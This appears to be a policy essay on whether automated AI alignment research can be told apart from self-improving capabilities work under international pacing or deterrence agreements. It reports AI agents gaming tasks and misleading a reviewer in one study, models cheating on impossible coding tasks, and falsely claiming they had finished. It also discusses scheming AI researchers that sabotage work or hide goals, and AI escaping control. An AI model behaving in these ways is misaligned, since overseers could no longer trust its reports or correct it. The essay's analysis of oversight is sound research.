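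Chen and colleagues were better prepared for cheating. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and a second AI compared the paper with the code. The agents had no access to the final benchmark. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that ran the same method again to get a better score. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer, for example by disguising a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The researchers warn that their agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more focused on its score might try harder.

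People still made the hardest judgement, which is whether the results together show that a new model is safe to use. Much of the dispute about automated alignment is over whether people could check an AI that made this judgement.

### Carlsmith's case for automation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the fullest argument for the plan in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He worries most about a future in which AI improves AI very quickly while slow and scarce human researchers do all the safety work. They would not have enough time unless AI development slowed a great deal.

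Carlsmith therefore recommends that researchers first aim for what Leike called an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves could also build an alignment MVP and let it help. That help might also let people build an aligned superintelligence when they could not have done so alone.

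He also expects developers to have a chance to try. An AI capable of escaping human control would probably also be capable of excellent alignment research, so there should be a period before any escape when some developer has a suitable system and only needs to get good work out of it safely. People could keep supervising the system throughout.

The plan can fail because people cannot tell good research from bad, because the AI schemes against them, or because developers do not give the work enough time, staff and compute. Carlsmith calls this last problem extremely serious and says he has no clever answer to it. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team suggests he is right to worry. He also thinks restraint on capabilities remains extremely important, so his argument for automation is partly an argument for the extra time that pacing or deterrence might provide.

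Carlsmith is more hopeful about checking some kinds of research than others. Work that tries to raise a number, which is common in capabilities research, is the easiest to check. Ordinary science is harder, but people have a good record of judging whether an experiment supports a hypothesis, and much alignment research is of this kind. Conceptual research is the hardest, since no experiment or proof can settle the question and people can only think about it. His examples are philosophy and forecasting, which some alignment research resembles, and he notes that both have a much weaker record of agreement and progress.

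He would automate the experimental work first. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on how to detect scheming, how AI can help people judge difficult work, and whether a model that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks they cannot. The results would help people trust AI with the conceptual work.

### The problem of checking alignment results

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, doubt that this will be enough even if no agent ever schemes. A developer that wants a better coding model can test its code, change the training and test again. But nobody can safely test a very powerful model by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so alignment researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, readings of a model's internals and experiments on weaker models. Researchers must then judge how much this evidence reveals about the powerful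 model, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement about such questions is systematically flawed.

They expect mistakes by AI agents doing research to be harder to find than those by human researchers. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that a person would not think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file with "scheming_test" in its name, which could alert the model being tested. Because the agents share the same training, many can make the same mistake at once.

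It is easy to become too confident in safety tests that share the same weaknesses. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in five chance that a new agent is scheming, and gives it three tests. Each test catches nine out of ten scheming agents and never fails an honest one. If the agent passes all three, and the tests have unrelated weaknesses, the chance that it is scheming falls to about one in 4,000. If the tests share a blind spot, so that any scheming agent that passes one passes all three, the chance is still about one in 40. A developer who wrongly assumed the weaknesses were unrelated would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about 100, even if it reported every test result accurately.

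In most sciences, later experiments expose errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and the mistake did little harm before they gave it up. But an alignment researcher who is wrong about a sufficiently powerful model may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

Current models give some reason for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of cases. People can catch this kind of dishonesty fairly easily today by running the code, but it would be much harder to catch in an argument that a new model is safe.

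Scheming would make these problems worse, because an AI researcher with its own goals could sabotage its work, hold back its best ideas or help its successor hide the same goals. Carlsmith sees three possible ways around this: scheming might not arise in the systems developers want to use, developers might detect and prevent it, or they might get useful research even from a scheming AI. He finds the last option quite frightening, because people would need very strong ways of checking everything the AI produced.

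Carlsmith's main reply about the difficulty of checking alignment research is that results are also often hard to judge in biology, engineering and capabilities research, which companies want AI to do too. The difficulty should slow those fields as well, so companies have a commercial reason to solve it. He accepts that this is only partly reassuring, since some alignment research may be harder to check than anything in those fields, and errors in alignment do more harm.

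One reader of the essay objected that revenue eventually shows whether a capability is real, but nothing comparable shows whether a system is aligned. Carlsmith restated another critic's related objection that developers will train AI to seek people's approval over long periods. The critic expected this to produce good results in most fields but fail in alignment, because nobody can punish an AI after it has taken over.

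Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to address the problem. Researchers could train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the good habits carrying over to tasks that people can't check, or they could use AI to break a hard judgement into easier parts. The first approach requires researchers to predict how a model will behave where they cannot measure its behaviour. Existing versions of the second, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, may not help people combine many pieces of related evidence.

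Anthropic's experiments do not settle this disagreement, because they were deliberately limited to problems that a benchmark could score. The results strongly support Carlsmith's first step, in which agents do experimental work that people can score. There is still very little evidence that agents can be trusted with the later steps. Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow when they turn to failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each experiment would take much longer. Capabilities research might then get ahead of alignment research.

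A wrong safety assessment could be worse for a rival than no assessment. One reason for a rival to tolerate a competitor's alignment research is that it should lower the risk of a disaster that harms everybody. But if AI agents produce a large body of convincing but mistaken evidence, the developer may release a dangerous system that it would otherwise have held back. An inspector from the rival country would find the error as hard to spot as the developer's own staff would, and would have less time to look for it.

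### How far AI research in general is automated

Alignment is a small part of AI research, and the evidence on automation across the whole field is mixed. In Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its own work, although AI was automating some parts of it. According to 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one in Business Insider, Google's report describes AI agents as assistants that greatly raise efficiency. The agents write most of the company's production code and fix bugs, but people still have to review code changes before submission.

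Others at Google sounded more excited. 凤凰网 reported that co-founder Sergey Brin told a company round table the same month that AI development was accelerating and that models had begun to help build their successors. Vihan Jain, who leads work on recursive self-improvement for Gemini, wrote that his colleagues were beginning to ask for a larger quota of Argon instead of raw chips. In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

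These accounts may be compatible. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than doing all of that alone. Such help could account for much of the recent gains even if the overall rate stayed the same, for instance because each further improvement was harder to find. Things may also have changed between October and late November. The speakers also had different incentives. A finding of rapid acceleration in a safety report would have invited demands for stricter safeguards, while an executive explaining a run of new products has reason to make the technology sound powerful.

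AI still seems unable to do work that needs varied skills. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate its staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

A rival deciding whether to protect automated alignment research would want to know whether automation helps safety or capabilities more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track this, along with measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people. Google's finding doesn't show which benefits more, because it covers AI R&D as a whole. Safety research is a small part of that, so it could be speeding up or falling behind without changing the overall result.

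## Whether automated alignment research can be separated from self-improving AI

A rival also has to consider that the same automated system could do both safety and capabilities research. MAIM's clearest red line is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors with very little human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if "a huge fleet of AIs" in a rival state were engineering the next generation by themselves, disruption would clearly be warranted.

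The plan to automate alignment research needs nearly the same fleet of AI agents as self-improving AI, because each generation of agents aligns a stronger one that then takes over the work. In the later stages, Bowkis and colleagues expect people to act much like a funding body that reads the results of a grant and decides what to fund next.

### What the two kinds of programme share

| | Automated alignment research | Automated capabilities research | Real difference |
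|---|---|---|---|
| Models | The developer's best general-purpose model | The same | None, unless a rule requires older models |
| Tools | Software that lets agents propose a training method, try it, score the result and start again | The same software with a different score | Very little |
| Chips | Few for remedies in small models, many for work on a new frontier model | Few for testing ideas, many for training a new frontier model | Only in quantity, and only if the alignment programme trains no frontier models |
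| Skills | Writing code, training models, reading results and judging whether a model is safe | Writing code, training models and reading results | The judgement about safety |
| Outputs | Remedies, tests and evidence about a model's safety | More capable models and cheaper ways to train them | Large, unless the alignment programme also produces stronger successors |

The tools of automated alignment research are especially easy to convert to capabilities research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a paper on the August experiment by Chen and colleagues, describes software that lets agents raise a model's scores on safety benchmarks while largely preserving its general capability. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, and the code is public. Replacing the flattery benchmark with a mathematics benchmark would give someone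 the beginnings of a capabilities programme.

An automated alignment research system might even work better if it were switched to capabilities research, because capabilities results, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, are easier to check. Agents that are good at alignment research can therefore probably do capabilities research too, but the reverse is less certain. Unfortunately, a rival would fear the easier switch, from alignment to capabilities research.

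Whether a programme amounts to a recursion depends mostly on whether it produces agents that are better researchers than its current ones and puts them to work. Agents that look for remedies in existing models do not do this, but the full automation plan does, even if every agent in it studies only safety.

### Diverting 5 percent of the work

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace. The copies would do as much work as about a million human researchers. If a developer ran this fleet under a safety exemption and quietly assigned 5 percent of it to capabilities research, with the rest doing safety work as promised, the diverted copies would do the work of about 50,000 researchers.

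A million AI researchers would not make discoveries a million times as fast as one, because they would duplicate work and wait for each other's results. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider a recursion that speeds up AI development only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

To see what diminishing returns do to the example, suppose that 1,000 people did the research before and that the full fleet makes it exactly ten times as fast. One simple formula that fits these numbers is

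speed = (researcher-equivalents / 1,000)^(1/3),

where a speed of 1 is that of the original human team.

| Share of the fleet diverted | Researcher-equivalents | Speed of capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 200,000 | 5.8 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 10 |

With 5 percent of the labour, the diverted agents would achieve more than a third of the full fleet's speed. Diminishing returns therefore make a small diversion more worrying, because the first agents assigned to a problem contribute the most.

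However, the formula assumes that the diverted agents have all the chips they need for experiments, and they probably would not. An agent working at 100 times human pace would do 50 hours of human work while waiting for one of the half-hour experiments that Chen and colleagues used. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, identifies two such obstacles. A fixed supply of compute limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. Forethought still thinks that if AI progress did become self-reinforcing, dramatically more advanced systems could follow within months without extra computing power.

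Suppose the programme has 100,000 chips and the diverted agents get 5 percent of those too. Training a new frontier model on their 5,000 chips would take nearly five years, given the nine million chip-days assumed earlier. They could still find better training methods in small experiments and pass them to a team with more chips, since a description of a good method would fit in an email.

The example also assumes a fleet that nobody has built yet. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the American think tank IFP, finds good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says that how much automation would speed up AI is far less well understood. The speeds in the table could easily be too high or too low by a large factor.

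Diverting agents would also be easier to hide than diverting people. A government that moved 50,000 human researchers to a secret project would have to recruit, house and pay them, and some might talk, as defectors from the Soviet biological weapons programme did. A few employees could redirect a fleet of agents just by changing its instructions.

### Whether to exempt it anyway

Hendrycks and colleagues write that if people start a recursion at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards, losing control is "highly likely and the default". Current safeguards are only moderately reliable, and every later stage depends on controlling the first. Nobody can rehearse the later stages at full scale without risking the disaster they are trying to avoid.

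Hendrycks and colleagues also want a very low tolerance for risk. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. For a chain of ten handovers between AI generations to meet that standard, each could have only about a one in three million chance of going wrong. No existing alignment test comes close to measuring a risk that small. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a recursion would still be too risky even if it were run for the sake of alignment.

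But their own plan for controlling a recursion depends on automated safety research. They suggest limiting what each AI can do, cutting it off from outside networks and monitoring it continuously. Because the AIs would change quickly, the safeguards would have to change quickly too, and under the plan AIs would research the improvements. The authors therefore have good reason to oppose an exemption for a recursion, but not one for automated safety research in general.

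Supporters of automation, such as Carlsmith, reply that human researchers may be too slow to keep up with AI capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

This reply is strongest when capabilities research already runs at machine speed, which deterrence is supposed to prevent. If deterrence works, human researchers have more time and automated safety research is less urgent. Amodei's pacing proposal aims for the same result without threats. If deterrence fails, someone already has AI recursively improving itself, and an exemption for safety research no longer protects much.

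The case for exempting automated research is therefore strongest during a standoff that both sides expect to end, since the exemption would let them learn more before then, though it may not let them learn enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the work, and thinks many years of slower development are needed. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policies for it.

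If rivals want to allow automated alignment research but not self-improving AI, they need a rule that separates the two. The main candidates are human approval, limits on the size of the research programme, a ban on using its results in new models, and a minimum age for the models that do the research.

### Human approval

A programme is not fully autonomous if a person has to approve what it does. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites scientists from several countries who called for a red line against any AI improving itself without explicit human approval.

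How much human approval slows safety research depends on how often it is required. If checking a piece of research takes a tenth as long as doing it, a thousand reviewers could keep up with 10,000 researcher-equivalents, or 1 percent of the fleet in the example. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that thorough human review limits machine speed to human speed. Requiring approval only before the developer trains a new frontier model and before that model starts doing research would slow safety research much less, because these events are rare.

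A developer could evade the rule by putting hundreds of changes into one request or by approving everything without reading it. Hendrycks and colleagues, writing about military AI, warn that a human overseer can end up reflexively clicking "accept, accept, accept". Even a careful reviewer would depend on evidence the agents gathered, and Bowkis and colleagues expect this evidence to become harder to judge as agents design more elaborate experiments.

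Human approval also does little to reassure a rival that fears domination. The person who approves each step works for the developer, and may approve a new model because it would put the developer's country far ahead.

### Limits on copies and compute

A limit on the number of copies is easy to state but does little to limit how much research they can do. In the example fleet, 10,000 copies do the work of a million researchers, but a faster model could do the same work with 1,000. Developers can also have one agent direct many smaller ones, and it is unclear how many copies that would count as.

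A limit on compute works better, provided it covers both running the agents and running their experiments. The developer can still choose how to divide the chips between the two. But the limit also slows safety research, especially studies of failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. And it can't stop agents from finding new training methods through small experiments, which may use no more compute than the search for a safety remedy.

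In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting only the compute used for capabilities research and moving the freed chips to customers and other work, including safety research. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute, while other research rises from 4 to 11 percent. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement by AI) by about a year.

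Protecting safety research would be good for safety researchers, but it would also encourage others to label capabilities research as safety research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25 percent, for work whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. Nobody would then have to judge whether the work was labelled correctly. A company would have little reason to use that compute for secret capabilities research, because its competitors would get the results too. But everyone else would also get them, which is a serious drawback if the results make dangerous AI easier to build.

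A developer could evade any compute limit by renting chips through another company, or by running its research agents on chips it reports as serving customers. Customers also use AI agents to write and test code, so the developer's research and customer use can look very similar from outside.

### Keeping results out of new models

An agreement could let AI agents do alignment research, such as testing and repairing existing models, but forbid developers from using the results to train stronger models. The research would then not help produce a better generation of AI researchers.

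If anyone did train a new frontier model, this rule would make it more dangerous, because the developer would have to leave out safety remedies that it knew to work. The rule makes sense only while training new frontier models is forbidden anyway, and it should end when that ban does.

A narrower rule could allow alignment fixes in new models but exclude anything that raises capabilities. However, training on human feedback made GPT-3 both better behaved and much more useful, so someone would have to decide whether to allow such methods. Excluding them would rule out some of the most effective safety methods, but allowing them would also admit a lot of capabilities research.

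Any version of the rule would also be very hard to enforce, because people remember what they have read. An engineer who knows that 90 of 100 training methods failed can save months of work without copying anything. A developer could also repeat a successful experiment elsewhere and claim to have discovered the method independently.

### Allowing only older models to do research

Lifland and colleagues also propose capping the capability of the AI that companies use for AI research. Their best guess at a rule is to allow only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow the growth of capabilities and delay the point at which AIs could sabotage the research or align the next model to themselves instead of to people. They designed the rule for American companies but consider it promising for international agreements as well.

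The age rule depends on a date, so an inspector would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety. It could also appeal to a rival that is slightly behind. If American models were nine months ahead of Chinese ones, American research agents under the rule would be about as capable as China's newest models, and the United States could not immediately use its latest advance to extend its lead.

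In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports a shorter waiting period and suggests starting with 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation as a sign of investor pressure to keep up with competitors.

Lifland and colleagues' rule covers AI research in general, including safety research. Amodei's would only forbid using a new model to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models, so the new model could apparently start on safety research at once. That is better for safety researchers, but someone would again have to decide which research was really for safety.

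Short waiting periods do not seem to slow AI much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because developers would keep doing research with their previous AI model, which would be nearly as good. Lifland estimates, with high uncertainty, that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months. If a nine-month wait had the same proportional effect as Gould and Bostock's 60-day wait, it would delay superintelligence by roughly a year and a half, but extrapolating this far from one model is risky.

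A nine-month wait would hinder automated alignment research. Chen and colleagues' experiment in August 2026 could have used only agents that finished training by about November 2025, which presumably rules out Opus 4.8. A longer wait also widens the gap between the agents doing the research and the model they are trying to align. Bowkis and colleagues explain that the automation plan relies on keeping this gap small, so that each model can align the next. If the rule slowed AI as intended, AI would progress less in nine months and the gap would shrink again, but probably not to the tiny step between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

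The rule would be much less of a drawback if it restricted only which models do research and let researchers study any model. Older agents and human researchers could then test, inspect and further train a new model from the day it was finished. They could have investigated Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders, for example, without giving Mythos 5 any research to do.

The date a model finished training is open to dispute, because further training can add a lot of capability. A developer could keep improving an old model and claim that it had finished training long ago, so the rule would have to restart the waiting period after any substantial further training. A developer could also have a new model write the research plan and an old one carry it out, or train the old model to imitate the new one. Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer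 could avoid it by making many small improvements. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that every improvement triggers a new wait.

The age rule would work best with a limit on compute and human approval for each new frontier training run. A dishonest developer could still divert 5 percent of its agents to capabilities research. But the agents would be older models with a limited supply of chips, and a stronger model built on their discoveries could not be put to work alongside them for another nine months.

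## Telling safety work from capabilities work

Someone has to decide which work a safety exemption covers, even if developers also accept limits on their chips and on the age of their research models. An inspector could judge a project by its stated purpose, the type of activity, its measured effect on capability, or whether the developer publishes the work.

### Four tests on one project

One example is the mixed project described earlier, an AI that checks claims about computer code and can also be used to train a better coding model.

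An inspector who judges by purpose would pass the project, because the team does want to catch false claims. The International Court of Justice used a better version of this test in its whaling case, comparing a programme's scale with its aims. The checker would pass that test too, because training it takes few chips.

Classifying work by type of activity requires the two sides to agree on a list in advance. IFP proposes something similar for automated research. Policymakers would specify which activities are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds, and encourage developers to move resources elsewhere once they cross one. A list is fairly easy to apply, because a company's logs show whether a job generated data, trained a model or only tested one. But safety researchers do most of the same things as capabilities researchers. Larsen and Dean include generating and filtering data among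 their central examples of capabilities work, but Kutasov and colleagues generated data to stop Claude models from blackmailing people. A developer might also filter its training data to keep a model from learning about weapons. The checker would be allowed only if the list let companies train models that grade code.

Measuring the effect on capability comes closest to what a rival cares about. The inspector would have the company train a coding model with and without the checker, then compare the two, but small gains are hard to detect this way. On a test of 500 questions that both models answer about 60 percent correctly, chance typically shifts the difference between their scores by about three percentage points, so the inspector could not be confident about a gain of less than about six points. With 10,000 questions, that threshold falls to about one and a half points, and comparing the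 models question by question would lower it further. But a developer can also make ten small improvements instead of one large one, and each might be too small to detect.

The result also depends on which tests an inspector uses. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, so an inspector who used only those would have concluded that human feedback reduced capability. Other effects take years to appear. Nobody could have measured how research on induction heads would help state space models until engineers had designed the new layer.

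Under a publication test, a project counts as protected if the company releases the checker's code and results, and the inspector does not judge the project. Once the checker is public, the company's competitors can use it to train their own coding models.

| Test | What an inspector needs | How capabilities work could pass | Safety work that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | A research plan and records to compare with it | Under a false label, or with an honest aim that requires a stronger model | Very little |
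| Type of activity | Logs of what each job did | As a permitted activity, such as a long series of "evaluations" | Remedies that require new data or further training |
| Measured effect | The model before and after, and tests the developer has not seen | If the gain is small, late or outside the tests | Human feedback and step grading |
| Publication | Proof that the company released everything | Openly, if the company will share the gain | Work that is dangerous to publish |

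### Compute disclosures

Larsen and Dean, writing for the AI Futures Project, have worked out in some detail how a company could classify its own work. Their scheme, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures, has four steps.

1. **Logging.** The company enters every job on its chips in a database, with the person or account responsible, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours. For a research job, the entry also includes the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs or agents that it started. When someone uses a finished model, the entry shows how much text the model processed and whether any of it will go into training.
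2. **Classification.** The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and estimate how many chips sat idle.
3. **Disclosure.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the share of compute that went to each use, its methods and its estimated error rate. It also describes about 30 projects outside capabilities research, which it picks at random in proportion to their compute.
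4. **Verification.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The links between jobs are especially useful for checking automated research. If an agent with a safety label starts a large training run, the database shows which agent started it. But the links depend on the logs, which would not include transcripts for customers whose data the company has agreed not to keep. Research that a company ran through such an account would be harder to recognise.

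Larsen and Dean want false disclosures to have consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California already requires large developers to publish, then moving to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect executives who could be held liable to check their own companies more carefully. This would not stop executives who decide to lie, or employees who hide work from them.

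In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 4 percent for other research. Another 19 percent serves customers, 4 percent runs classifiers that detect misuse, and 7 percent is idle. The remaining 2 percent serves customers whose conversations are used for training. Larsen and Dean also count this 2 percent towards capabilities.

The invented company looks quite realistic. Its 4 percent is about 6 percent of all its research compute, and Anthropic also used about 6 percent of its AI research compute for safety research in one week of July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's measurements. Among research that AI carried out, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it left out work that improves both safety and capability. It adds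 that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share does not necessarily mean little effort. One week at one company is not much evidence, and other companies might sort the same jobs differently.

### What the rule does to mixed safety work

Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capability as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Their definition would include human feedback, AI feedback, step grading and the code checker. Testing a finished model for deception would not count unless the company used the results to make the model more capable.

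Interpretability is harder to place. On a strict reading, the discovery of induction heads would have made interpretability capabilities research, though nobody knew that when the research began. But Larsen and Dean also define the category of other research as work with "minimal" effects on capability, so an auditor would have to decide whether a small effect disqualifies a project. They admit that a crisp definition is difficult and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little, as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from compute outside the capabilities category.

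In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that meets three conditions. Reducing the compute used for capabilities work should actually slow progress, the definition should still work when companies relabel their projects, and experts should apply it in much the same way. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three, but they make exceptions so that companies can use the remaining compute to improve safety and people outside the companies still have access to the models.

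One of these exceptions covers "narrow safety activities", and Westover and Sheffield suggest removing it if the definition proves too hard to apply. They would much rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. A rival would probably agree, since a missed capabilities project puts the rival at risk, while restricting a safety project sets back the developer.

The rule allows mixed safety work but makes it compete with pure capabilities research for chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and may use 15 percent of them for capabilities. A safety team that wants 3,000 chips to develop a better form of human feedback is asking for a fifth of that allowance. Managers worried about competitors will prefer projects that raise capability, so the mixed projects that get chips may be the ones that raise it the most. Mixed projects that improve safety a lot and capability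 only a little would have the most trouble getting chips.

Small experiments, such as training on the advice examples from *Teaching Claude Why*, would use very little of the capabilities allowance. For larger projects, an agreement could set aside part of the allowance for mixed safety work. Someone would have to judge which projects were mainly about safety, but a mistake would not increase the total compute for capabilities.

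### Requiring publication instead

The August 2026 publication rule mentioned earlier avoids most of this classification. Lifland, Larsen, Dean and colleagues combined the 25 percent minimum for published safety work with a requirement that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, including secret capabilities research.

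The government would measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust the minimum shares if the models were still improving too quickly. For the company in the example, 25 percent would be about six times the compute it now gives to research outside capabilities.

Publication would make mislabelling less rewarding and let outsiders notice a blatant violation, such as a large run that trained a better coding model and tested nothing else. But the rule does not prevent capability gains. A company that was behind might be happy to publish a more efficient training method if it hoped to get other companies' methods in return.

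The auditors' work would be simpler, but they would still have to confirm that the published code was the code that ran and that the company had not held back its most useful results. They would also have to decide which work could stay secret. A team that studies how models help people make pathogens has good reason not to publish everything, and a company could claim similar dangers for work it only wanted to keep from competitors.

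In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR argues for going much further. She supports the "total research transparency" in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Roughly speaking, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and customers' data would stay protected.

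Cotra's argument draws on her experience of assessing companies from outside. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to work out in advance what argument it would make, then justify each question by its link to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but not for a detailed description of a company's training process, although the answer might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the replies, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

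With full transparency, scientists could study the work before deciding what to worry about. Competitors' researchers, who know best what to look for, could then point out violations. Rules could also be less exact. For example, several companies have said they do not want to put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning. How much is too much is hard to define, but an expert might easily judge it from the training code. Cotra adds that openness would make it much harder for a company to build secret loyalties into systems that governments and armies use.

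This approach would make safety labels much less important. A Chinese official could have scientists read the code of an American alignment project to see how it might be used, instead of relying on the project's name or on an American auditor.

The main objection is that the same openness gives away capability gains, as happened when OpenAI published its work on human feedback. Cotra concedes that her preferred regime would destroy some extremely valuable intellectual property and erase much of the United States' lead over China. Countries that have accepted no limits can also read what is published. Cotra expects the world will probably have to settle for a narrower system based on outside audits.

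The August rule has a smaller version of the same problem. If 25 percent of a leading company's compute produced published research with large capability spillovers, every other developer would advance, and a limit on the company's remaining research would slow AI less than it appeared to. The strict November rule keeps more of this research secret, but it depends on reviewers who can recognise when research advances capabilities. A reasonable compromise would be to publish work that mainly finds failures and let auditors examine new training methods in private.

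### How often a check would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate check would produce many false alarms if most companies were honest. Suppose a company declares 1,000 safety jobs and 20 of them are really capabilities work. A check that catches 90 percent of mislabelled jobs would flag 18 of the 20. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 correctly labelled jobs, that adds 49 more. Only 18 of the 67 flagged jobs (27 percent) would be mislabelled.

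This result is useful to an ordinary auditor, because reading 67 files is much quicker than reading 1,000. But a government that treated each flag as proof of cheating would be wrong nearly three times out of four, and under AI deterrence it could attack a laboratory that had kept to the agreement.

The reliability of a flag depends on how common cheating is. If p is the share of declared safety jobs that are mislabelled, then

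share of flags that are right = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)).

| Mislabelled jobs in 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2 | about 50 | 3% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

A developer that believes its staff are honest and a rival that suspects widespread cheating could therefore reasonably disagree about what the same flagged job means. The total number of flags would help settle the disagreement. The check should flag about 67 jobs if 20 are mislabelled and about 220 if 200 are, so a count close to 67 would be good evidence against the rival's suspicion. Both sides would have to trust the check's error rates, which they could estimate beforehand by planting jobs they knew were mislabelled.

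A second check would also help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would cut the 67 flagged jobs to about 19, about 16 of them mislabelled. But as with tests for scheming, the second check would add little if both shared a weakness, such as relying on the same misleading project description. A dishonest developer would also learn which jobs get flagged and disguise its other jobs accordingly. And the two mislabelled jobs that the first check missed might be the largest of the 20.

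Larsen and Dean do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to exploit its loopholes. They are most worried about companies that use compute outside the audited system or misclassify capabilities work, and they warn that both can happen without deliberate deception. They believe stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities might be using 21 percent. The error would also be larger than the 4 percent that their example company gives to other research.

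The 30 random project descriptions offer some protection against mislabelling. If mislabelled projects used 5 percent of the compute outside capabilities research, the chance of at least one appearing in a given report would be about 79 percent (1 − 0.95^30). If they used 2 percent, the chance would be about 45 percent in one report and 70 percent over two. A reader would still have to recognise the project as mislabelled from the company's description.

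### What compute accounts miss

Auditors have to establish that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that there are no others. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any rule on AI research needs both checks, including a rule about the age of research models. Otherwise, a company could break the rule on chips it hadn't declared.

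Compute is still one of the better things to inspect. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls it one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because developers cannot build frontier AI without it. Inspectors can also count chips. However, the amount of compute a project used may bear little relation to the value of what it discovered.

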